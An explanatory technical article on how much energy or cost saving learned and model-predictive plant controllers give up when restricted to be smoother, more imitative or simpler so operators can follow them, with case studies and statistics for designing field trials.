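# The performance cost of keeping learned controllers recognizable to operators

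## How plant controllers save money and why operators want to recognize their moves

Process control is the automatic adjustment of valves, pumps, fans and heaters to keep a plant, a building or a utility network at the conditions its owners want. Simple feedback loops and fixed schedules do most of this work, while operators watch from a control room. Since about 1980 engineers have added controllers that optimize with a model of the process, and more recently controllers that learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A learned controller can cut energy use or raise output, but it may also move the equipment in ways that puzzle the operators responsible for the plant, who can switch it off. Engineers can make it easier to follow by training it to move smoothly, keeping it close to what operators have done before, or restricting it to simple rules, but each of these measures may reduce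 the savings. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much saving is lost in each hour of operation and how many more hours operators leave the controller running.

### A distillation column and its limits

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The feed enters partway up. A reboiler at the base turns liquid into vapour, which becomes richer in the more volatile component as it rises, and a condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as the top product, the distillate, and the rest runs back down the column as reflux, which makes the distillate purer. The less volatile component leaves at the base as the bottoms.

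An operator can change the reflux flow and the rate of boiling (boilup), for example by opening a steam valve. Quantities that a person or a controller can change in this way are manipulated variables. The purities of the two products and the liquid level in the column are controlled variables, which the plant has to hold at a target (the setpoint) or within limits. A limit may come from a customer (a minimum purity) or from the equipment (the most vapour the column can carry). Engineers call feed rate and weather disturbances because they affect the column but nobody in the control room chooses them.

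Plants tend to earn most when they run close to a limit. In *Active constraint regions for optimal operation of distillation columns*, Jacobsen and Skogestad modelled a column that splits an equal mixture of two components. The distillate sells for $2 a mole if it is at least 95% pure, with nothing extra for higher purity, and the bottoms sells for $1 a mole. At a feed of 1.2 moles a second, a mass balance on their figures shows that making 97% distillate, with the bottoms composition unchanged, would shift about 2% of the distillate into the cheaper stream. The extra separation would also take more steam. The best distillate purity is therefore exactly the minimum, a rule engineers call "avoid product giveaway".

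Which other limits matter depends on prices and the feed rate. When energy is cheap, it pays to boil harder and recover more of the valuable component from the bottoms, so the bottoms comes out purer than its customers require. In the modelled column, with energy at $0.01 per mole of vapour, boilup reaches its maximum once the feed passes 1.233 moles a second. When energy costs more than $0.0144 per mole, the extra boiling no longer pays, and the bottoms purity stays at its required minimum. Above a feed of 1.435 moles a second, no setting satisfies all the limits. An economically ideal controller would therefore change which limits it holds the column against as prices and the feed rate change, and an operator who had not followed the prices might see no reason for it.

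A real column fluctuates, so if its average purity were set at exactly 95%, half the product would fail. The average has to stay inside the limit by a margin called the back-off, which can be smaller when the process is steadier. Most of the money that advanced controllers save comes from reducing the back-off. *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (2008), an *Oil & Gas Journal* article by two employees of a vendor of monitoring software, put the typical reduction in variability at about 50% and the benefit at about 1.4% of operating costs. It attributed most of the value to running closer to limits, which the lower variability allows. Richard McCormick, a systems integrator interviewed in Hebert's *Under the Hood with MPC* (2012), said that such control removes the "safety cushion" that keeps a process away from its real constraints and varies with the operator's knowledge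 and experience.

The controller transfers variability from the controlled variables to the manipulated ones. For example, purity stays steady because the steam valve moves more. Operators then see more movement in the equipment they used to handle themselves, and a rule that forbids this movement may also reduce the savings.

### Three kinds of controller

Most plants rely on fixed rules and proportional-integral-derivative (PID) loops. A fixed rule can be a simple timetable. In an example from *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a building holds its heating setpoint at 69.8 °F from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and lowers it to 60 °F at other times. A PID loop compares one measurement with its setpoint and adjusts one manipulated variable in response. Its output is the sum of three terms, which are proportional to the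 present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. If the temperature in a column falls below its setpoint, the loop opens the steam valve, and an operator can see both the cause and the response on a single trend chart. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe PID as the most widely adopted controller in industry and credit its simplicity, robustness and low cost.

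Model predictive control (MPC) handles many variables together. At each step, typically about once a minute, the controller uses a model of the process to predict how the controlled variables will respond to possible future moves. It then computes the sequence of moves that best meets the targets within the limits, applies only the first, and starts again with fresh measurements. Its objective usually includes a penalty on moving the manipulated variables, known as move suppression, which engineers can raise to make the controller's moves gentler. In the lecture *MPC in Statoil*, Strand, a specialist at the Norwegian oil company, places PID on a time scale of seconds, MPC on minutes and plant-wide optimization on hours, with MPC normally adjusting the setpoints of the PID loops below it.

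In reinforcement learning, a computer program finds a control rule by trying actions and collecting scores. The rule is called the policy, and it turns what the controller measures into an action. Four terms describe the training:

- The state is the information available to the policy at one moment.
- The action is what the policy does with the manipulated variables.
- The reward is the score that follows.
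- The return is the sum of rewards over time, often with later rewards discounted, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) test a learned controller on historical data from a Belgian offshore wind farm. The state contains the estimated price for correcting grid imbalances, the forecast grid surplus or shortage, the farm's deviation from its schedule so far, the estimated error in its power forecast, and the minute within the current quarter-hour. The action is how far to set the farm's output from its schedule. The reward is the payment or charge when the quarter-hour closes. Each quarter-hour is a separate episode, so the return equals that payment or charge.

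Distillation columns fit the same scheme, and a learned policy already runs one at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. The policy, from the automation company Yokogawa, controls a column that purifies butadiene. Neither PID nor advanced process control, the industry's name for MPC and related methods, had kept the column's level steady while making full use of waste heat. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports that operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. Engineers built a simulator from plant data, trained the policy in it, and eventually connected the policy to the valves. The policy has been in routine use for more than four years, and the company says it uses about 40% less steam than manual control.

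A policy is trained only to maximize its reward, so its behavior depends heavily on how engineers write that reward. In Yokogawa's (2023) announcement of the controller's adoption at the column, Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, called reward function design the key to reinforcement learning. A reward based only on saving steam and holding the level doesn't measure whether operators can follow what is happening.

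### What "recognizable" means

A controller is recognizable when an operator can tell what it is doing and roughly what it will do next, without needing a full explanation of the mathematics. The operator infers the controller's aim from its moves (steam is falling because the column is drawing more waste heat) and its next move from that aim (more waste heat has become available, so the steam valve should close a little).

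At Yokkaichi, operators could not always make these inferences at first. During the first 35 days of automatic operation, in early 2022, several operators called a member of the production team to ask whether they could stop the AI. According to Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, the AI "could do things with the valves that they had not thought of". One team member attributed this to the policy's ability to work both valves at the same time, which a person cannot do. Before automatic operation began, operators had spent six months reviewing the policy's recommendations and entering the ones they accepted by hand. Before that, engineers had sent the policy back for more training whenever its behaviour was hard to explain. The team says the operators are now comfortable with it.

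Model predictive control (MPC) has the same problem as learned policies. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, a 2015 conference paper by Forbes, Patwardhan and other engineers from Honeywell, Saudi Aramco and the University of British Columbia, compares MPC with separate single loops on a paper dryer with two steam pressures and two moisture readings. When a disturbance pushes both moistures off target, the single loops bring the first moisture back to its setpoint, but the second steam pressure reaches its maximum and leaves the second moisture too high. MPC instead over-dries the paper at the first point to bring the second moisture closer to target. This compromise is correct, but to an operator used to single loops, the controller seems to have overreacted. Forbes and colleagues add that MPC's moves become harder to understand as the number of variables grows, and that a smaller MPC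 makes it easier to anticipate what will happen when someone takes a variable out of service.

Recognizability also depends on things outside the policy, including displays, training and practice. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, analysed how operators worked with MPC and found that the usual tables of numbers, spread over several pages, did not support monitoring or diagnosis. They redesigned the display without changing the control method. McCormick warned in Hebert's article that operators quickly lose the feel for how far to move the manipulated variables once MPC does it for them. An operator who no longer adjusts the steam valve has less to compare the controller's moves with.

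### Three restrictions

Researchers mostly make learned controllers easier to follow by changing the policy itself. The unrestricted controller is trained for performance alone, and a restricted controller solves the same task under one of three added requirements.

A smoothness penalty discourages the policy during training from changing its action sharply over time or between similar states. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds the squared difference between the actions in consecutive states to the training objective. The method raises the weight of this term steadily from zero, so that the policy can discover rewarding behaviour before the penalty has much effect. On the column, such a penalty would favour gradual valve changes over rapid back-and-forth ones.

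An imitation constraint keeps the policy close to recorded actions. In its most extreme form, behaviour cloning, the program ignores rewards and learns only to reproduce the recorded action in each state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a clone cannot easily improve on the behaviour it copies, and it lists gentler methods that pursue reward while staying near the data. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes a policy cloned from records of a polymer reactor under proportional-integral control (PID without the derivative term). The clone reproduced average behaviour reasonably well but was slow to correct the polymer concentration, probably because slow corrections dominated the records.

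A simple policy class restricts a policy to a form such as a short decision tree, a few linear loops or a sum of simple curves. Bruninx and colleagues first trained a neural network for the wind farm, then trained a sum of curves and two-variable maps to copy it, which is called distillation. The copy was readable, but one curve raised the farm's output whenever the farm had already delivered more than its schedule. That made sense if the controller was delivering extra on purpose, but not if the wind was stronger than forecast. The researchers replaced the curve with a term that a market expert could defend. The structure can also be chosen before training. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) kept the familiar recipe and linear controllers of a simulated batch reactor and used reinforcement learning only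 to tune their parameters.

### Two claims and a gap in the evidence

Whether to accept any of these restrictions depends partly on how much it reduces performance. A restriction cannot improve on the best possible policy, because a search over all policies includes every policy in the restricted set. But training seldom finds the best policy, so in practice a restricted controller may perform much worse than an unrestricted one, about the same or even better, and only experiments can show which.

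The other claim is that operators leave recognizable controllers on for longer. Forbes and colleagues write that an operator with confidence in MPC and an intuition for how it acts "is likely to keep it running", while one who does not understand its actions may turn it off each time and perhaps leave it off for the rest of the shift. They base this on experience and offer no data. The Yokkaichi column does not fit the claim well, because a policy that surprised its operators stayed on for years. This suggests that people can learn to recognize unfamiliar moves, although ENEOS had screened out behaviour that its engineers could not explain, and operators could always return to conventional control.

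The second claim is hard to test because a restriction is only a proxy for recognizability. Ahn and colleagues want smooth actions to limit oscillation, mechanical wear, hardware risk and energy use in robots, and they measure the high-frequency content of the action signal. But a steam valve can move smoothly to a position that no operator would have chosen. Cloned behaviour will look familiar only to people who know the controller or the colleagues that produced the records. Simple structure is an imperfect proxy too. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) repeats an older observation that a deep decision tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network, and uses computing time and memory as stand-ins for human understanding. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) relies on the number of leaves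 in a tree and notes that only user studies could show whether smaller trees are easier to understand.

Such studies are rare. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the literature on explainable and interpretable AI and found 18,254 papers, of which 128 included any kind of study with people. One of the exceptions in reinforcement learning is *ReShap* (2026), whose participants looked at situations from Atari games together with a readable policy and worked out which action it would take. They also watched clips of the original and readable policies playing and rated their trust in each on a five-point scale. The first task would transfer to a control room with little change. Operators would look at the column's recent trends and predict which way the steam valve will move next, and they would be scored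 on the number of correct answers.

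## Measuring the margin: baselines, the formula and plant trials

An engineer who restricts a controller to make it recognizable also needs to know how much saving the restriction gives up. Measuring this requires three controllers on the same plant: the unrestricted controller, the restricted one and a fallback, which is whatever runs the plant when the new controller is off (older automatic control, fixed rules or an operator). The engineer chooses a unit, runs all three under the same conditions, and divides the restricted controller's gain over the fallback by the unrestricted controller's gain over the fallback. The result depends heavily on the choice of fallback, how well the unrestricted controller learned its task, and whether the runs took place in a simulator or on the plant.

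### The unit and the boundary

Total cost rises with load, so cost per unit of output is easier to compare between periods. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, tested a learned controller on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. They measured operating cost in cents per kilowatt-hour, including electricity, gas and maintenance, minus a credit for electricity the factory generates itself. They also reported measures such as carbon dioxide emissions and shortfalls in supply temperature, because security of supply and equipment wear have no direct price. The size of the gain depends on the measure. In their simulations, the learned controller cut cost by 18% and emissions by 9%.

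A cost comparison is also fair only if the controllers provide the same service. Any heating controller can save energy by letting the building get cold, and a distillation column can save steam by making a less pure product. The limits on temperature or purity should therefore be fixed before the trial, and any violations reported next to the cost.

Measurements have to cover everything the controller affects. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulated a two-zone building in Indiana over five very cold days. An optimizing controller ran one zone, a quarter of the floor area, and ordinary control kept the other at a constant temperature. Heating the first zone cost $8.34 instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of 18%. But that zone was cooler and drew heat through the inner walls, which added $1.21 to the cost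 of heating the other zone. The saving for the whole building was $0.62 on a bill of $40.66, or about 1.5%.

When energy prices change slowly, this overestimate divided by the true saving equals the rate at which heat passes between the two zones (per degree of difference) divided by the rate at which it passes from the controlled zone to the outdoors. In the example these rates are 90 and 45 watts per degree, so the overestimate is twice the true saving. If the controlled zone has no outside wall, none of the apparent saving is real. Khabbazi and Kircher note that 46 of 80 field papers on commercial buildings controlled only part of a building, and that none of the 46 explicitly accounted for this heat flow in its reported savings. A similar problem occurs in process plants when a column saves steam by sending a less pure stream to the next column, which only moves the cost there.

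### The formula and the choice of fallback

With a cost *C* for each controller, the share of margin kept is

r = (C_fallback − C_restricted) / (C_fallback − C_unrestricted)

The denominator is the optimization margin, the most that the learned controller saves without restrictions. An r of 1 means the restricted controller keeps all of that saving, and an r of 0 means it is no better than the fallback. If the margin is positive, a negative r means the restricted controller is worse than the fallback. For profit or output, where more is better, both subtractions are reversed.

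Both gains are measured relative to the fallback, so a poor fallback makes the same loss look smaller. In the invented example below, the unrestricted controller costs $900 a day and the restricted one $920, so the restriction costs $20 a day whichever fallback is used.

| Fallback controller (invented figures) | Fallback cost per day | Unrestricted gain | Restricted gain | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
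| Badly tuned | $1,200 | $300 | $280 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary | $1,000 | $100 | $80 | 0.80 |
| Well tuned | $940 | $40 | $20 | 0.50 |

A vendor measuring against the first fallback could correctly advertise that its readable controller keeps 93% of the savings, and a sceptic measuring against the third could correctly object that it loses half of them. The loss in money per day doesn't depend on the fallback, so it should always be reported with r.

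The fallback should be the controller that would run if nobody installed the new one. If the plant's existing loops are in poor condition, though, maintenance alone could achieve part of the margin. An engineer who could retune those loops in a week should do so first, or at least report r against both the existing and the retuned loops. The 40% steam saving at the Yokkaichi column is ambiguous in the same way, because the company compares the learned policy with operators who moved two valves by hand. The margin would probably have been smaller against a good automatic controller, if one had worked there.

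A change of baseline can also be mistaken for a change in the controller's performance. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe work by Silvestri and colleagues, who trained a policy for a building that stores heat and cold in its structure. In simulation, the policy held temperatures as well as an ideal MPC but used 29% more energy. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The first result compares the policy with an ideal optimizer and the second compares it with rules, so the apparent improvement doesn't show how well the simulator predicted the building.

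### Why the unrestricted controller is a doubtful yardstick

The denominator of r also depends on how well the unrestricted controller was trained. Suppose that the unrestricted controller in the invented example reaches only $950 a day because training stopped too early. Against the $1,000 fallback its gain is $50, the restricted controller's gain is still $80, and r is 1.6. The restriction would then appear to improve the gain by 60%, but it may only have made training easier. That is useful to know, but it doesn't mean that a recognizable controller has no performance penalty, because a longer training run or a better reward might still find the $900 policy.

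Training results also vary from run to run, because training starts from random numbers and explores at random. If five unrestricted policies, trained identically except for their random starting numbers, cost $900, $910, $915, $930 and $960 a day, r for the same restricted controller at $920 would range from 0.80 to 2.0. A study that trained each controller once could report a value anywhere in that range.

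Three habits reduce the problem:

- Train several policies of each kind, with the same effort spent on tuning, and report the spread.
- Pick the best policy on one set of conditions and measure it on another, because the winner of any contest has usually had some luck.
- In a simulator, add a benchmark that doesn't depend on training, such as an optimizer that knows the model and the future weather exactly.

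The ideal MPC in Silvestri's simulations provided the last of these. The 29% gap suggests that the learned policy missed considerable savings, though part of the gap may reflect the optimizer's perfect knowledge, which no real controller has. A distilled policy, such as the curves copied from the wind farm's neural network, is naturally compared with its teacher, but the teacher may also miss savings, so a student could match it perfectly and still be mediocre.

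Even a controller that its designers call unrestricted usually has some limits. The learned controller in Darmstadt could choose only between off and two preset temperatures for each heat source, and a rule kept each of the two combined heat and power units running for at least three hours once it had started. Lademann and colleagues say that the preset temperatures made operation more stable but limited the possible savings. If a further restriction there reduced the savings only slightly, the existing limits might already have ruled out the savings it would otherwise have removed.

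### A controller that saved money only in simulation

The Darmstadt study also shows how a simulated margin can disappear on the plant. The network has two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make heat and electricity, a boiler, a storage tank, and a second tank that acts as a buffer between the heat sources and the users. The existing controller follows fixed rules. The learned policy, trained in a simulator, chose a new action every three minutes. After calibration with plant data, the simulator's totals over a two-day check differed from the measured ones by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several calibrated parameters reached the edge of their allowed ranges, which suggests errors in the model or the measurements.

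In simulation, the two controllers ran for 90 days under identical conditions and from the same starting states. On the real network, each ran for three days with the same production mode, heat demand and electrical load, but the tanks' starting temperatures differed between the two trials.

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Plant: rules | Plant: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
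| Operating cost (ct/kWh, lower is better) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply temperature shortfall (K, lower is better) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%, higher is better) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh, lower is better) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward (higher is better) | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

The learned controller saved 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in simulation but cost 0.3 cents more on the plant. The cost difference on the plant is weak evidence by itself, because three days is a short trial and the starting states differed. The shortfall in supply temperature is stronger evidence. It was more than three times that of the rules, and Lademann and colleagues name it as the cause of the worse total reward.

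In both settings the policy used the storage tank constantly, switching often between charging and discharging, and never ran the second heat and power unit. It also did not shift production to hours with favourable electricity prices, which is one of the main reasons for having storage. The researchers attribute this to the lack of forecasts among the policy's inputs, the weights in the reward and the discounting of later rewards. They add that behaviour so different from the familiar rules may reduce operators' acceptance. Since the policy behaved much the same in both settings, the lost saving is probably due more to the simulator or the particular three days than to a change in the policy.

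The formula gives misleading scores for results like these. On the plant, the optimization margin was 8.3 − 8.6 = −0.3 cents. A hypothetical restricted controller that cost 8.4 cents would score r = 0.33, as if it kept a third of the savings, although it would cost more than the rules. One that cost 8.2 cents, the cheapest of all, would score −0.33. When the margin is zero, negative or too small to distinguish from noise, studies should omit the ratio and report only the cost differences.

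Dividing a gain measured on the plant by a margin from the simulator is just as misleading, because the result mixes the effect of the restriction with the simulator's errors. In Darmstadt, those errors may have been as large as the whole simulated margin.

### How few comparisons reach a real building

Most margins reported in the literature nevertheless come from simulation. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found that only 4% of 2,892 relevant papers on the two methods in buildings describe field demonstrations. They also cite an earlier review by Wang and Hong, in which about 11% of 77 reinforcement learning studies took place in real buildings. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that most studies of traffic, railways, river flow and building automation also stop at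 simulation.

Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71% of the field demonstrations they reviewed used protocols that could make the estimated savings unreliable. In the other 29%, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, weighted by trial length. These savings are relative to each building's previous control, so they are optimization margins in the sense used here. If the margin is 13%, a restriction that raises a building's cost by 2% of the old bill removes about 15% of the margin.

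### A field comparison in one house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, report one of the few field trials to compare a learned controller with MPC. In an occupied, all-electric house of 208 square metres in West Lafayette, Indiana, each controller adjusted a heat pump's thermostat setpoint once an hour. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C for the rest of the day. In the baseline, the heat pump followed the thermostat without a supervisory controller. The learned controller began by imitating the existing control and then updated its own parameters, mostly once a night. Neither it nor the MPC is a restricted version of the other.

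The team alternated the baseline and MPC during the winter of 2022–23. The learned controller ran on its own two winters later, from 23 January to 23 February 2025. They kept only days when a single controller ran for at least 20 hours, and for the learned controller they also dropped days with communication problems. That left 65 days of baseline, 23 of MPC and 23 of the learned controller.

To correct for weather, they fitted a straight line to each controller's daily electricity use *E*:

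E ≈ β (x − x₀)

In the first analysis, *x* is the day's average outdoor temperature, and x₀, about 9.8 °C, is the temperature at which the fitted heating use falls to zero. All three controllers share x₀, so they differ only in their slopes β. The saving is therefore one minus the ratio of the controller's slope to the baseline's, which doesn't depend on the weather. For each degree below x₀, the baseline used about 5.25 kWh, MPC 4.29 kWh and the learned controller 4.14 kWh. The estimated savings were 18.1% for MPC (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%) and 20.9% for the learned controller (2.6% to about 38%).

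Part of that saving came from keeping the house colder. The indoor temperature averaged 19.9 °C under the baseline, 19.1 °C under MPC, 18.3 °C under the learned controller and 19.5 °C under the occupants' own schedule. The occupants reported discomfort three times in the month with the learned controller. Mulayim and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature as *x*, which excludes savings from letting the house cool. By this measure, MPC saved 11.3% and the learned controller 8.0%.

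For illustration, if MPC were the restricted controller, r would be 18.1/20.9 = 0.87 in the first analysis and 11.3/8.0 = 1.40 in the second. Both analyses use the same data and differ only in the correction. The second seems fairer here because the learned controller kept the house more than a degree below the temperature the occupants had asked for. That analysis would be too strict if a controller had saved energy by letting unused rooms cool.

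The difference between the two controllers was not statistically significant in either analysis. In the first, the interval for the difference ran from the learned controller saving 25 percentage points more to MPC saving almost 20 points more. The trial supports the claim that both controllers saved energy compared with the baseline, but it can't establish that they performed equally well.

### Running a plant trial

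A plant trial should alternate the controllers over short periods, in an order fixed or drawn at random beforehand. If each controller runs in a different season, its effect can't be separated from that of the weather or, in a building, the number of occupants, as Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out. The comparison in the Indiana house has this weakness, because the learned controller and the baseline ran two years apart and other things in the house may also have changed.

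The length of each period should depend on how long earlier control continues to affect the plant. A day may be enough for a house, but a factory with large storage tanks may need several, because each controller starts with the tanks as the previous one left them. The engineer can discard the first hours after every switch, or put a value on the stored heat at the start and end of each period. If the stored heat isn't valued, a controller could appear cheaper to run just by emptying the tanks on its last day. Khabbazi and Kircher avoided this problem in their simulation by requiring the controlled zone to end at its starting temperature.

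The engineer next corrects for outside conditions. For a column, this might mean fitting daily cost against feed rate, feed composition, outdoor temperature and energy price, with a separate term for each controller. The correction should include only variables that the controllers cannot change. Feed rate belongs there if somebody else decides it, but reflux flow doesn't, because the controller saves money partly by changing it, and correcting for it would remove some of the effect that the trial is meant to measure. The exception is a second analysis, as with the house, that deliberately includes such a variable to find out how much of the saving came from one particular choice.

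The plant should also log which controller was active each minute, the commands it sent, how the equipment responded, and every override, including its time, its reason, and the person or safety rule responsible. In Darmstadt, a safety rule switched the network to the old rules whenever the buffer temperature left its limits and returned control to the policy afterwards. Researchers at the factory published their data as *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, which keeps the controllers' own results separate from monitoring records taken every 60 seconds, so an engineer can check whether the equipment carried out the commands. In the Indiana house, failures of outside data connections and measurement systems interrupted the learned controller five times, for about seven days in all. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading back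 the thermostat setting after each command, because a controller that keeps learning would otherwise learn from actions that never took place.

Operators tend to override the controller on difficult days, when cost is high, so dropping those days from the comparison means judging the new controller on easy ones. It is safer to calculate the result twice. The first calculation counts every day under the controller the schedule assigned, even if it was overridden, and measures the overall effect of installing the controller. The second uses the override log to count only the hours when the assigned controller was in charge, which comes closer to the margin per running hour. A large gap between the two results means that overrides substantially affect the comparison.

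Plant staff will sometimes refuse to run the unrestricted controller, perhaps because its behaviour worries the operators. The engineer can then compare the restricted and unrestricted controllers in the simulator, report r as a simulated figure, and use plant trials only to compare the restricted controller with the fallback.

### How many days a trial needs

Suppose that daily cost fluctuates with a standard deviation of 10% of its average and that the true difference between two controllers is 2%. The engineer wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference (the power of the trial) and accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists (the significance level). If the days are independent, the number needed for each controller is

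n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (10/2)² ≈ 392

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Comparing two controllers takes about 784 days in total, and comparing three takes more than three years. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as long.

Most daily noise has known causes. If a correction for weather, load and feed explains three quarters of the variance, the standard deviation falls from 10% to 5% and the trial needs 98 days per controller instead of 392. In the Indiana house, outdoor temperature explained at least 82% of the variance in daily electricity use. A correction that good would shorten the trial to about 71 days. The house still ended with wide intervals because its daily use varied far more than 10% before correction. Under the baseline, a day 10 °C colder took about 50 kWh more.

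Pairing works in a similar way. The engineer runs the two controllers on neighbouring days, in random order, and analyses the difference within each pair. If the costs of neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.8, the trial needs 392 × (1 − 0.8), or about 80 pairs. Pairing and correction both remove the effect of the weather, so their benefits overlap and the engineer can't multiply them. Simulators allow perfect pairing because each controller can face the same weather and demand.

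The same correlation makes a trial less informative when each controller runs in one long block. If the variation left after correction still has a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, a long block of days gives only about a third as much information as the same number of independent days, so the trial needs nearly 1,200 days instead of 392.

A report of "no loss" from a short trial is weak evidence. With 30 independent days per controller and 10% noise, the 95% interval for the difference is about 5 percentage points either way. Even a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a 5% loss, which could be the whole optimization margin. If the true loss were 2%, the chance of a significant difference would be only about 12%.

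An engineer claiming that a restriction reduces performance by less than 2% should set that tolerance in advance and check that the entire confidence interval for the loss lies below it. If the true loss is zero, the trial needs about 392 days per controller, before any correction, to have an 80% chance of passing this test.

The ratio r is even harder to estimate because it combines two uncertain gains. In an invented plant with the same 10% noise, the unrestricted controller saves 10% and the restricted one 8%, so r is 0.80. If the measured gains exactly equal the true ones, the 95% interval for r after 392 days on each of the three controllers is about 0.68 to 0.94 by Fieller's method, a standard way of putting an interval on a ratio. After 30 days on each, the interval is about 0.36 to 1.45, which is too wide to show whether the restriction reduces the savings at all.

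## What simple policies cost: trees, additive models and PID structures

An operator can read a decision tree with eight outcomes in a minute but cannot read a neural network with 10,000 parameters. Published estimates of the saving lost when a readable policy replaces the network vary widely. A readable policy for a Belgian wind farm lost 12% of the neural policy's saving. Decision trees for a data centre's cooling lost most or all of the saving, while a tree for a power grid outperformed the network it copied. All of these results come from simulators.

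### How engineers copy a neural policy

Most simple policies in this literature come from distillation, with a neural network as the teacher and the simple policy as the student. The work has four steps:

1. Train the teacher by reinforcement learning, usually in a simulator.
2. Run the teacher and record its inputs and its action at each moment. For a distillation column, one row of the table would hold the temperatures, flows and levels at a given minute and the steam valve position that the teacher set.
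3. Fit the student to the table, so that its action in each recorded state comes as close as possible to the teacher's.
4. Put the student in control of the simulator, so that its own actions determine which states come next. Engineers call this a closed-loop test.

The usual fitting rule minimizes the average squared difference between the teacher's actions *a* and the student's actions *â* over the *M* rows of the table:

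L = (1/M) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²

Fitting gives a measure of copying accuracy, such as the share of the variation in the teacher's actions that the student reproduces (R²), or the share of states in which the two choose the same action. The closed-loop test gives the cost or reward. A student can do well on one and badly on the other, partly because the fitting rule gives errors of the same size equal weight in all conditions. For example, a five-point error in a valve position counts the same whether steam is cheap or expensive.

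Small errors can also accumulate. A slightly wrong action moves the plant to a state that the teacher would not have reached. The table has no rows for that state, so the student's next action is likely to be worse. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a master's seminar project, describes two remedies for this problem, known as covariate shift. One is an algorithm called VIPER, which runs the student, records what the teacher would have done in the states the student reached, adds those rows to the table and refits the student. It also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward. The other is to add random disturbances to the teacher's actions while recording, so that the table includes examples of the teacher recovering.

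### The wind farm: trees and additive models

Bruninx and colleagues distilled one neural policy into several kinds of student policy and measured the cost of each, so we can see where the loss arises. The policies control Norther, a 370-megawatt wind farm, and each policy's cost is the farm's average net payment when a quarter-hour closes. They trained on 18 months of data from 2022 and 2023 and tested on the remaining six months. The policies ran only in a simulator, which recalculates the settlement price with the Belgian grid operator's formula because a farm this large can move the price.

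A decision tree compares one input with a threshold, then another, until it reaches an end point, or leaf, which holds a single action. A tree that makes two comparisons in a row (depth 2) has at most four different actions, and one of depth 3 has at most eight. An additive model works differently. It calculates a contribution from every input and adds them up:

action = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(zᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

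Here β₀ is a constant and the *z* are the inputs, such as the estimated price and the forecast grid surplus. An engineer can plot each fᵢ as a curve for one input and each fᵢⱼ as a heatmap for a pair of inputs. The contributions of different inputs can offset each other. In one case that Bruninx and colleagues explain, the model set the farm 35.2 megawatts below its schedule. A strongly negative price estimate contributed the largest cut. The forecast of only a moderate grid surplus raised the setpoint, as did the payment the farm could already expect for that quarter-hour, while a surplus at both the grid and the farm lowered it again. A market expert can go through these contributions one at a time and dispute any of them.

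The full additive model has five curves, one for each input, and ten maps, one for each pair of inputs. A shorter "expert" version has one curve and six maps, because the researchers kept or added only terms they could justify. Its single curve depends on the price estimate, so the model resembles a rule already common in the industry. In the study, that rule cuts the farm to its minimum output when the estimated price is below −€186 per megawatt-hour, follows the farm's schedule between −€186 and €230, and has the farm produce all it can above €230.

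The table gives each policy's average cost in euros per installed megawatt per quarter-hour. The last two columns show *r*, the share of the margin kept, calculated from those costs with each of two fallbacks.

| Policy | R² with the teacher | Cost (€) | r, fallback is no control | r, fallback is the price rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 3.22 | 0 | – |
| Price threshold rule | – | 1.47 | 0.58 | 0 |
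| Tree, depth 2 | 0.38 | 1.21 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Tree, depth 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Additive, expert | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Additive, expert, value-weighted | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Additive, full | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
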